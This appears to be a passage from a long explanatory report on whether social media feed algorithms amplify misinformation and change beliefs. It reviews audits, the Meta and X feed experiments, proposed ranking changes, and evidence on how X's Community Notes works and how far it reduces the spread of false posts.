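| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 3.0 | 12% |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 11% |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 8% |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1% |

Low-credibility accounts drew more interactions than high-credibility ones on every platform studied except LinkedIn, where the difference was not statistically significant. Science Feedback calls this advantage the "misinformation premium" and treats it as a sign of algorithmic amplification. The figures don't establish that algorithms cause the advantage, because there was no comparison with a different kind of feed. Low-credibility accounts might have the same advantage in a chronological feed.

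Part of the low-credibility accounts' advantage comes from account size. Large accounts tend to get fewer reactions per follower, and on X the high-credibility accounts averaged about a million followers, compared with 115,000 for the low-credibility ones. When the researchers compared accounts within four size bands, the advantage on TikTok disappeared in three of them. On YouTube it fell from 11 times overall to between 2.4 and 6.6 times within the bands. On X, low-credibility accounts were well ahead in every band, so size doesn't fully explain the advantage there.

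People may also react more strongly to low-credibility accounts. On X, these accounts got about ten times as many interactions per follower as high-credibility accounts and about five times as many views per follower. They therefore got about twice as many interactions per view, and that part of their advantage is due to the audience. The fivefold gap in views is better evidence of amplification, though views can also come from search, reposts and links on other sites.

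On four of the six platforms, accounts in the "neither" column drew even more interactions than the low-credibility accounts. News organisations publish many routine items that few people react to, so the low-credibility accounts' advantage over them may have more to do with strong opinions than with falsehood. On the other two platforms, Facebook and YouTube, the low-credibility accounts were far ahead of both other groups.

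The researchers' method of finding accounts may also exaggerate the gap. One of their two lists contained the accounts with the most total views on each platform. A small account can get onto that list only if its posts do unusually well, and the low-credibility accounts were mostly the smaller ones. However, the other list, which fact-checkers drew up from their own experience, gave broadly similar results.

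Between the two rounds, the advantage on X rose from about 4 times to about 10 times. The rise may reflect which accounts were in each sample more than any change in X's ranking, because among accounts that the researchers tracked through both rounds, engagement changed by similar amounts for the two groups.

### What does 25% of posts mean?

The 25% for TikTok comes from keyword searches, so it does not mean that a quarter of everything people watch there is false. The searches used about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The researchers then excluded entertainment and other irrelevant posts, abusive posts, and posts that supported a misleading story without making a false claim.

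A different list of keywords would have produced a different figure. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first round and found that the choice of keywords can add more uncertainty than the limited number of posts does. The rates also vary by country, with TikTok's at about 39% in France and 17% in Spain.

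A 2026 audit for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, however, found that outright misinformation was relatively rare. Researchers ran 24 automated accounts on Instagram, TikTok and X in Finland, France and Romania, and classified 1,719 political posts, of which 67% were unverifiable opinions. The two results are compatible because the audit covered only political posts, while in Science Feedback's sample health accounted for 43% of the false posts and national politics for only 12%.

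Neither figure measures amplification, because both combine the effects of ranking, searching and following.

### Studies of hostile and partisan posts

People often cite three other studies as evidence that feeds promote misinformation, but none of them measured whether posts were true. A post's hostility doesn't show whether it is true, since an angry post about a real vote in Congress can be accurate and a friendly video can falsely claim that essential oils cure cancer.

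Milli and colleagues measured amplification by comparing how often an account appeared in two feeds. In the version of their study published in 2025, they found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that attacked the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown users more posts they already agreed with.

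*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines a related conflict between what people value and what they react to. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed an extension that collected their For You and Following feeds, and completed a survey about 19 values, such as tolerance and humility. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the For You feed than posts that matched them.

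The likely reason is replies, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm seems to have learned more from replies than from other reactions. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the system no longer favours replies in this way and that X's new bonus for replies to mutual followers had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

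The third study, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* by Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), audited TikTok using automated accounts. From 30 April to 11 November 2024, the researchers launched 21 new accounts a week, each with a stated age between 22 and 24, according to PsyPost. They attempted 567 runs and could use 323. The main finding is in the title of an earlier version, *TikTok’s recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025).

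A partisan skew could increase exposure to falsehood if one side's posts were false more often, and Twitter's right-leaning accounts did encounter more rumours. To find out whether this happens on TikTok, researchers would have to check the accuracy of the videos. In *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ran about 200 automated accounts during the same election, but they too studied exposure to news and politics, not accuracy.

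### The case that people seek falsehood out

Some researchers think algorithms get too much blame in this debate. Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2024 that most people see little false or extreme content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small minority who already hold strong views and look for such content. David Rothschild, a co-author, told Knowledge at Wharton that demand appears to be a bigger issue than algorithms.

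They object especially to large numbers given without context. Facebook reported in 2017 that posts by a Russian propaganda operation had reached as many as 126 million Americans. But those posts made up only about 0.004%, or one in 25,000, of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds.

Exposure to misinformation can be extremely uneven. Grinberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 US election. Suppose that 1% of the posts people see on a platform come from such sources and that everyone sees the same number of posts. With the same concentration, these posts would make up 80% of what the most exposed 1% of users see and only about 0.2% of what everyone else sees, so the overall average of 1% would describe neither group.

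There is also evidence that recommenders can lead people away from fringe material. In 2024, Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a test on YouTube in which automated accounts first watched the same videos as real users. Some accounts then kept copying the users' choices, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied people, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of such content. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

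Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow had a similar effect. In a separate 2022 audit, Duskin and colleagues found that accounts that followed these suggestions had less politically uniform networks than accounts that followed people their contacts had retweeted. The people in the networks built from suggestions were also less likely to share false election stories.

This is strong evidence against the claim that algorithms routinely turn uninterested people into consumers of extreme content, but weaker evidence that recommenders don't amplify falsehood. The 0.004% figure covers only one Russian operation, and studies that rate sources miss false claims by ordinary users. The YouTube test measured partisan slant and, like the audits of X and TikTok, did not test accuracy.

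Demand and amplification can also increase exposure together. In the Twitter audit, the ranked feed doubled how often right-leaning accounts encountered rumours, even though those accounts had never clicked on one. Whom they followed explained more of their exposure than the ranking did. For real users, earlier recommendations may also have influenced whom they follow. If most of the extra exposure goes to a small minority, it will barely change the average over all users, which is one reason Budak and colleagues want platforms to report exposure among the most exposed users.

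User demand better explains misinformation in TikTok's search results than in its main feed, where people choose few of the videos themselves. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) tested searches about breast cancer with 30 new accounts, using wording that suggested an interest in medical information, alternative medicine or other patients' stories. The wording was strongly associated with how much misinformation appeared. People who search for natural ways to shrink a breast lump are asking for a certain kind of answer, but they may not want false information.

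### Platform by platform

The most direct evidence comes from X. In 2022 its ranking increased exposure to election rumours for accounts with right-leaning networks, and reduced exposure to unreliable links for everyone. The ranking probably amplifies some falsehoods for some users, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that it favours falsehoods in general. The size of the effect today is unknown because X has replaced the system that Duskin and colleagues tested.

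Facebook's ranking could show people more misinformation or less, depending on its settings. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's chronological feed contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked feed, at a time when emergency measures may have been in force. Bandy and Diakopoulos used web-browsing data from the same election and concluded that Facebook amplified low-quality publishers overall, but that changes to its ranking reduced visits to them. Instagram's chronological feed, tested in the same experiment as Facebook's, also contained more untrustworthy content than its ranked feed.

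The best-designed test of YouTube's recommendations suggests that they make what people watch more moderate, at least in political slant. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that subscriptions and links from other sites help to bring people to extremist channels, which also points to viewers' own demand. Neither study covers health or other subjects, and the large advantage of low-credibility accounts in Europe is a reason to test those in the same way.

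TikTok had the highest rate of false posts in both European rounds, about 20% and then 25%. Its recommender chooses nearly everything in the main feed, so it delivers many false posts. It is unclear whether it delivers more than another system would, because TikTok's feed has no natural chronological version to compare it with. Low-credibility accounts had little or no advantage over others of similar size, which suggests that the recommender does not especially favour them. High-credibility accounts also gained followers faster on TikTok, at 4.3% a month compared with 1.6% for low-credibility accounts, whereas on X low-credibility accounts grew faster.

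Neither European measure shows any sign of a problem on LinkedIn. The way LinkedIn ranks posts may not be the reason, though, because its users and topics differ so much from those of the other platforms.

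## Does the extra exposure change what people believe?

On Facebook and Instagram, experiments that greatly changed how much people saw from untrustworthy sources did not measurably change their beliefs. An experiment on X found that its ranked feed shifted some political opinions, but it did not test whether people believed more falsehoods. To measure an effect on belief, researchers have to change some people's feeds, leave others unchanged, and then survey both groups. Auditing feeds is not enough, because someone can see a rumour without believing it.

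### Experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Meta, which owns both platforms, let academics run several such experiments around the 2020 US election. One of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the usual ranked feeds.

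The users with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the share of their Facebook content that came from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher than in the control group, while their exposure to uncivil content was almost halved. Yet after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, political participation or polarisation.

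The chronological feed changed several things at once, so some effects may have cancelled each other out. For example, seeing more posts from untrustworthy sources could have made people more hostile to the other party, while seeing fewer insults could have made them less hostile.

The control group's feed was also unusual, because Meta's 63 temporary election measures were reducing the visibility of unreliable news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the proportion of untrustworthy news among news views on Facebook fell by about 24% in that period. But this doesn't explain why attitudes stayed the same, because having less unreliable news in the control feed increases the difference in exposure between the two groups.

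Two companion experiments cut exposure to untrustworthy sources as a side effect. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds and found no detectable effect on which factual claims they thought were accurate. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), showed people about a third fewer posts from sources that shared their politics and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

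Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues published a more direct test from the same project in July 2026, in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. They counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta had given it at least two strikes for posts that fact-checkers rated as misinformation. Nearly 16,000 consenting users took part over the same three months. The researchers removed posts by these sources from the feeds of half the users, which cut their exposure there by about 70%.

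Total views of untrustworthy sources fell less, by about 54%. On Facebook, the daily average fell from 5.6 views to 2.6, according to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), and on Instagram it fell from 22.9 views to 10.6. People presumably still saw some of these posts outside the feed.

The researchers then compared the two groups on ten measures per platform, such as whether people believed false claims, how well they could tell true claims from false ones, how much they trusted the media and how polarised they were. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure, even among the people who had seen the most content from these sources beforehand.

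The change in what people saw was small in absolute terms. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation, points out in an article for the University of Technology Sydney that the treatment removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, and about 12 of 1,050 on Instagram. On Facebook, that is roughly 270 posts over the three months.

Giving up Facebook entirely did have some effect on beliefs. Another experiment in the project recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random subset to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Those who left Facebook knew less about current events but were better at telling true claims from false, and modestly less likely to believe three false claims. In a 2018 experiment, however, the political knowledge of people who left Facebook for a month became less accurate. Neither experiment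 can separate the effect of ranking from that of everything else people do on Facebook.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The X experiment ran in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users and paid them to use either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could study the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

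The table compares people who switched with people who stayed on the feed they already used. The differences are in percentage points.

| | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
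| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second column is. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The estimated effect of switching it off was close to zero. That comparison involved three times as many people, which made it precise enough to rule out a move back of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

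Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persisted because the ranked feed led people to follow new accounts. By the end, the chronological feeds of those who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Anyone who later turned the ranking off would keep seeing those posts. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence in ways the researchers didn't measure. They were older and better educated on average, but adjusting for such differences did not change the result.

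This may partly explain the results on Facebook and Instagram, where participants had used ranked feeds for years before the experiments began. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Facebook's chronological feed increased exposure to untrustworthy sources, and that had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that most exposure to untrustworthy sources came from accounts people had chosen to follow, not from recommendations or reshared posts. If what happened on X also happened on Facebook, recommendations may have prompted some of those follows. That possibility weakens the argument that the exposure reflects user demand.

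The X experiment provides no direct evidence about misinformation. Whether inflation matters more than healthcare is a matter of judgement, and someone can come to dislike Zelensky after reading true posts as well as false ones. The ranked feed did contain fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11% against 27%) and more from political activists (27% against 22%). Activists may be less accurate than news organisations, but the researchers didn't check.

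Partisanship and hostility towards the other party did not change. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the ranked feed showed more conservative posts to Democrats too. This half of the experiment had only 1,206 people, too few to reliably test differences between such groups.

### Do heavy users believe more falsehoods?

Another way to look for an effect is to test whether people become worse at recognising falsehoods in periods when they use social media more. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) did this with two groups of Americans in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. They surveyed the first group five times around the 2020 election and the second seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic, from December 2020 to June 2021. The first group began with about 1,400 members and the second with about 1,200. Software also recorded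 how much 624 people in the first group and 1,010 in the second used each platform.

Before each survey, the researchers picked true and false news stories that had recently drawn many reactions on social media. Participants rated a statement about each story on a scale from definitely true to definitely false. The researchers used these ratings to calculate how well each person told true statements from false ones, where 1 is a perfect score and 0.5 is no better than chance. The average score was about 0.75.

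People who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not score significantly lower, even when they called the platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube more scored very slightly higher in both groups, as did those who reported using Twitter more during the pandemic. These links disappeared when the researchers used recorded activity instead of self-reports, so they probably reflect errors in people's memory of their own use.

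The study was observational, so other changes in people's lives could hide an effect or create the appearance of one. Time is also a crude measure of exposure, because an hour of cooking videos counts the same as an hour of election rumours. The study is stronger evidence against the idea that social media makes most of its users more gullible than against the idea that particular feeds mislead particular people.

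### What can a null result rule out?

A study that finds no statistically significant effect (a null result) can rule out only effects large enough for it to detect. This is a particular problem when exposure is concentrated. According to AdNews, 23% of US Facebook users accounted for 80% of exposure to untrustworthy sources in 2020. These sources made up 1.1% of what the median user saw, but at least 14% of what the most exposed 2.5% of users saw.

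A hypothetical trial has 8,000 people in each group, including 200 heavy consumers of untrustworthy sources. Suppose removing these sources lowers the heavy consumers' belief in a false claim from 55% to 45% and has no effect on anyone else. Belief across the whole group then falls by only 0.25 percentage points, while chance alone could produce a difference of 1.5 points. If the researchers compared only the heavy consumers, 200 against 200, they would detect the drop about half the time.

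Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues examined the most exposed people separately and found no effect, though Rizoiu notes that the estimates for that group are less precise. The result makes a large effect on most users unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the small minority for whom an effect would matter most.

Three months may also be too short to detect a change in beliefs, and removing a source of false claims doesn't remove beliefs people already hold. A seven-week experiment on X did shift opinions, so short experiments can detect some changes. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (2025) reports these gains from another experiment, which gave users incentives to follow news organisations. What people see in their feeds can evidently change their beliefs, though adding reliable news may have a larger effect than removing a few unreliable posts.

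An experimenter also can't isolate participants from everyone else. Someone whose feed no longer contains an election rumour can still hear it from a relative, a talk radio host or the president. In Guess and colleagues' experiment, the chronological feeds also contained posts from friends whose own feeds were still ranked. Those friends may have been passing on things they saw because of the ranking. If a rumour reaches both groups in these ways, the experiment will underestimate the effect of removing it from everyone's feed.

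### Misleading posts that nobody flagged

Removing flagged sources does not remove misleading posts from sources without strikes. Meta's fact-checking partners published only about 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, although software then applied their verdicts to many matching posts. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues counted everything these checks missed as trustworthy.

A post can also mislead without being false. During the vaccine rollout in 2021, the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story whose headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine". The headline gave only the order of events, but readers could easily conclude that the vaccine had killed him. The UTS article cites an estimate that unflagged misleading vaccine content had 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers flagged. Nobody has made an equivalent estimate for the 2020 election,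 but if the same were true of politics, an experiment that removed every flagged source would leave the content responsible for most of the impact in both groups' feeds.

### Does Meta's role make the results less credible?

Meta paid for the July 2026 study's recruitment and data collection, and twelve of its 30 authors are current or former Meta employees. The academics say they agreed in advance to publish whatever they found without interference, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* (2026). The lead academics had the final say over the text, and the researchers registered their outcomes beforehand.

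These safeguards make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unwelcome result, but they do less to prevent the company from influencing which questions the researchers asked. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous and transparent but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Meta also controlled the systems that measured exposure, and its emergency changes altered the feeds during the experiments. In the removal study, though not in the chronological one, those changes made an effect harder to find because they left fewer untrustworthy posts to remove.

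Researchers can no longer repeat the removal study under normal conditions in the United States, because Meta has ended its fact-checking programme there, which produced the strikes.

### Could ranking change what people write?

Clementson argues that authors learn from the ranking what to post. If they do, the ranking would over time change which posts are available to everyone, including people who never use a ranked feed, and all these experiments miss that effect.

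An experiment that changes individual readers' feeds can't detect how ranking affects what authors post. Suppose 5% of the posts on a platform are misleading, and that this rises to 10% over two years as authors learn what the ranking rewards. Researchers then move half of their participants to a chronological feed. Both halves still see posts from the same pool, so about 10% of what each half sees is misleading. The researchers find no difference, even though ranking has doubled everyone's exposure.

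Milli and colleagues make the same criticism of the Facebook and Instagram experiments in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects because they arise only when many people adjust to one another.

There is good evidence that ranking gives authors a reason to adapt. In the X experiment, the average post had about 13,000 likes in the ranked feed, against about 2,800 in the chronological feed. Activists gained exposure under ranking, while news organisations lost more than half of theirs. People who switched to the ranked feed also followed more conservative activists, so those activists gained a lasting audience. X now labels posts designed to attract replies, which suggests that some authors already write to suit the ranking formula.

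Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, describe how this could become a cycle. Whether or not a post is accurate, likes reward the person who shared it, and algorithms show well-liked posts to more people, who can then like them too. Munger, a political scientist who has long argued that researchers neglect the supply of content, considers the influence of audience feedback on authors "by far the largest effect" of social media.

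But audiences can reward the authors they like without any ranking. People also click "like" on chronological feeds, and tabloid editors learned what sells long before recommender systems existed. To support Clementson's claim, researchers would have to show that ranking changes what people write more than likes and follower counts already do, and that the change favours falsehood. It might not, because authors whose readers value accuracy might learn to check their facts, and authors can become angrier without becoming less truthful.

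A direct test would randomise authors instead of readers. A platform could stop using predicted engagement to distribute the posts of some randomly chosen authors for a year. Fact-checkers who didn't know which group each author was in could then compare what the two groups wrote. But authors copy one another, so those in the experimental group might still imitate posts that did well under the usual ranking. Changing the ranking for whole countries would largely avoid this problem, but a trial in 20 countries would give researchers only 20 units to compare.

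Researchers could run a cheaper test by studying changes that platforms make for their own reasons. If X stops giving credit to reply bait for its predicted replies, as its published code now describes, researchers could track authors who post on both X and another platform. If Clementson's account is right, those authors should gradually post less reply bait on X than on the other platform. Researchers could also fact-check the same posts to see whether they became more accurate.

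## Which changes to feeds reduce the spread of misinformation?

Community Notes, X's user-written corrections, probably have the best evidence of any remedy now in use. Once a note appears, people repost the misleading post about half as often. But most misleading posts never get a note, and the rest usually get one after most of their audience has seen them. Other remedies change the ranking formula, slow sharing or cut off advertising money. Each needs separate evidence of its effects on exposure, sharing and belief.

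### Requiring replies before a post spreads

X's formula adds up predicted reactions, so enough likes can make up for a lack of replies. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao propose keeping the sum but multiplying it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1:

S = S_sum × σ((S_slow − θ) / scale)

S_slow is the part of the sum that comes from predicted replies and quotes, and θ (theta) is a threshold the platform chooses. The σ term is the gate. It equals one half when S_slow equals θ, and the scale determines how sharply the gate opens around that point.

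Suppose θ is 1, the scale is 0.5, and two posts each have a sum of 2, so they would tie without the gate. The first post gets 0.75 points from predicted replies and the rest from likes and reposts. Its gate is 0.38, which cuts its score to 0.76. The second gets 1.75 points from predicted replies, so its gate is 0.82 and it ranks well ahead with a score of 1.64.

Li and Gao tested several thresholds in their simulation of X, holding total exposure fixed:

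| Threshold θ | Low-credibility posts' share of exposure | High-credibility posts' share of exposure | Expected engagement per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.9% | +2.3% | +9.4% |
| 1 | −5.0% | +3.9% | +17.4% |
| 2 | −8.1% | +6.4% | +37.4% |

These are proportional changes. At a threshold of 1, for example, a 20% share of exposure would fall to 19%.

Changing the weights worked less well than the gate. Of 2,083 other sets of weights, 74% shifted exposure towards low-credibility posts. Setting the weights of likes and reposts to zero achieved 7% of the gate's effect. The best set achieved 75% of it, but ranked posts on predicted quotes alone.

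The gate did not reduce engagement in the simulation, partly because the top 10% of posts were the same with and without it. This should reassure platform operators, but it also casts doubt on the benefit, because people mostly read the top of a feed. If X ranked 1,500 posts for someone, the top 10% would be 150 posts, more than many people read in one visit. The simulation also counts changes in the middle of the ranking, which a real user might never reach. Only an experiment on a real feed could show how much the gate changes what people see.

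Li and Gao also argue that the gate would be harder to manipulate than the plain sum, because replies take more effort to fake than likes. They didn't test this, and language models can now write replies at very little cost. People may not need fake replies to raise their posts' scores. Suppose adding a provocative question to the post with few predicted replies raises its predicted chance of a reply from 5.6% to 13%. With a reply weight of 13.5, the plain sum rises by half, from 2 to 3, while the gated score more than triples, from 0.76 to 2.46. For posts near the threshold, the gate therefore gives people a stronger reason to write reply bait than the existing formula does. To prevent this, X would have to detect such posts reliably and ignore their predicted replies.

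The gate also doesn't target false claims, and in the simulation it moved posts with misleading claims down slightly less than other posts. Li and Gao tried to correct this by training a text classifier on 400 rated posts and multiplying the gated score by g^η. The factor g falls towards zero as the classifier's estimate that a post is misleading rises, and η (eta) controls how strongly g affects the score. At η = 1, misleading posts moved down, but the posts that relied most on quick reactions no longer did. At η = 0.15, misleading posts moved down more than others, and the posts most reliant on quick reactions kept 97% of their original demotion. The classifier was trained on a small set of posts about one election, so this is only a proof of concept.

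### How Community Notes chooses a note

X's Community Notes adds information to a post instead of changing its rank. Volunteers propose notes, and other volunteers rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that a simple majority decided which notes appeared until March 2022. X now uses bridging, which favours notes that people with opposing views agree are helpful.

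The software models each rating as

rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user × f_note

Here μ (mu) is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_user is how generous the rater is. The two f terms place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from who agrees with whom. If the rater and note are on the same side, the product of the f terms is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The remaining term, i_note, is the helpfulness that shared views and generous raters can't explain.

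In Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, the current main rule requires i_note to be at least 0.40 and f_note to be between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some other checks. Suppose that μ is 0.2, that all raters are equally generous (i_user = 0), and that each has an f_user of either +1 or −1. Two notes each receive 100 ratings:

| | Helpful ratings, f_user = +1 | Helpful ratings, f_user = −1 | Total approval | i_note | f_note |
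|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings. Note A would win a majority vote, but bridging rejects it and accepts note B, which has fewer supporters but some on both sides.

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls i_note towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings that contribute no helpfulness:

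i_note = r × k / (k + 9)

where k is the number of ratings and r is the score they would give without the penalty. With an r of 0.5, note B scores 0.46 after 100 ratings but only 0.34 after 20, and it reaches 0.40 at 36.

This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but also holds back good notes. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that passed every main check except the one on i_note. About a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they had. Many never will, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

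### How much do notes reduce the spread?

Studies that Laprevotte cites found that Community Notes cut reposts of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one research team estimated a 61% reduction in spread and later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Timing and coverage may explain much of the difference. Notes have typically appeared after a post has already received about 80% of its engagement. If a note halves the remaining 20%, the post's total engagement falls by only 10%. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that, between January 2021 and January 2025, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ended up with a published one. If all posts with a proposed note had audiences of similar size, notes would have reduced their combined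 engagement by about 1.4%. So even if notes have a large effect on the posts that display them, the effect across the platform can be hard to detect.

Published notes took 26 hours to appear on average, and part of that delay comes before anyone rates the note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for raters to reach a verdict. A faster rule for publishing notes can shorten only the second wait. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong as that of several already published notes and its opposition is no stronger than theirs. In a replay of notes from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule published about 36,000 additional notes. For notes that X also published, it was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

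Notes can take even longer to appear in a crisis. The think tank ISD studied a sample of widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, which took 46 hours on average to appear.

Recent estimates of how often Community Notes appear on false claims vary with who picks the claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no notes on 93.1% of false claims on X about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, examined posts that the news agency AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on 20.5% of those on X but only 3.0% of those on Instagram.

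Meta replied that its newer programme labels twice as many posts a day as its former US fact-checkers did. But the number of notes is a poor measure of how many falsehoods they correct. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) draws on 6,519 notes published on Meta's platforms before the midterms. About a quarter concerned US politics, and many contained opinions or unnecessary context.

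Bridging works least well when people disagree about the facts themselves. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, a false rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in a ballot count. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes how people proposed about fifty notes to correct it, but none appeared because raters couldn't agree. More raters wouldn't necessarily have helped, since the formula treats a correction that only one side accepts much like a partisan opinion.

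Raters can also stop agreeing about a note after it appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Once a note was visible, raters whose views differed from its writer's rated it down more often.

Some of the voting against corrective notes on X is organised. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that corrected one of the channel's claims. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, though it might have done so anyway. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5% to 20% of raters could coordinate to keep targeted helpful notes from appearing. The simulations also suggest that polarisation could let many unhelpful notes through. However, medical professionals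 judged 98% of X's real notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

In experiments, people who saw community notes were better at identifying misleading posts. The notes also reduced belief in these posts and the intention to repost them about as much as links to related news articles did, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025).

Adding a note to a post also makes the replies angrier. Neither X nor Meta automatically lowers the rank of posts with notes, so a ranking formula that rewards replies could partly offset the fall in reposts. Li and Gao's gate has the same weakness, because posts expected to start arguments would pass it more easily.

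Correcting users doesn't seem to change what they post next. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, followed 19,854 X accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts. They compared these accounts with similar ones whose posts had proposed notes that had not appeared. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they posted or how many misleading posts they wrote. But the quarter of accounts that had written the most misleading posts before the note posted 10.2% more after it. The researchers didn't assign notes at random, so something else may explain that increase, but the study gives little reason to expect notes to reduce the supply of false posts.

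### Demotion, friction and other changes

A platform can lower the rank of accounts that repeatedly post falsehoods. The closest evidence is a 2020 experiment by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, in which removing such sources from feeds did not measurably change beliefs. Ranking them lower would presumably reduce exposure less than removing them, though doing so in every user's feed might also reduce resharing.

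Friction makes sharing slower or harder for every post, true or false. In October 2020, Twitter began showing an optional comment box to people who tapped the repost button. The company reported that reposts and quotes together fell by 20%. It ended the experiment in December because the quotes showed little sign of extra thought, with 70% under 25 characters. These short quotes are also a reason to doubt that people reflect as much when quoting as Li and Gao assume.

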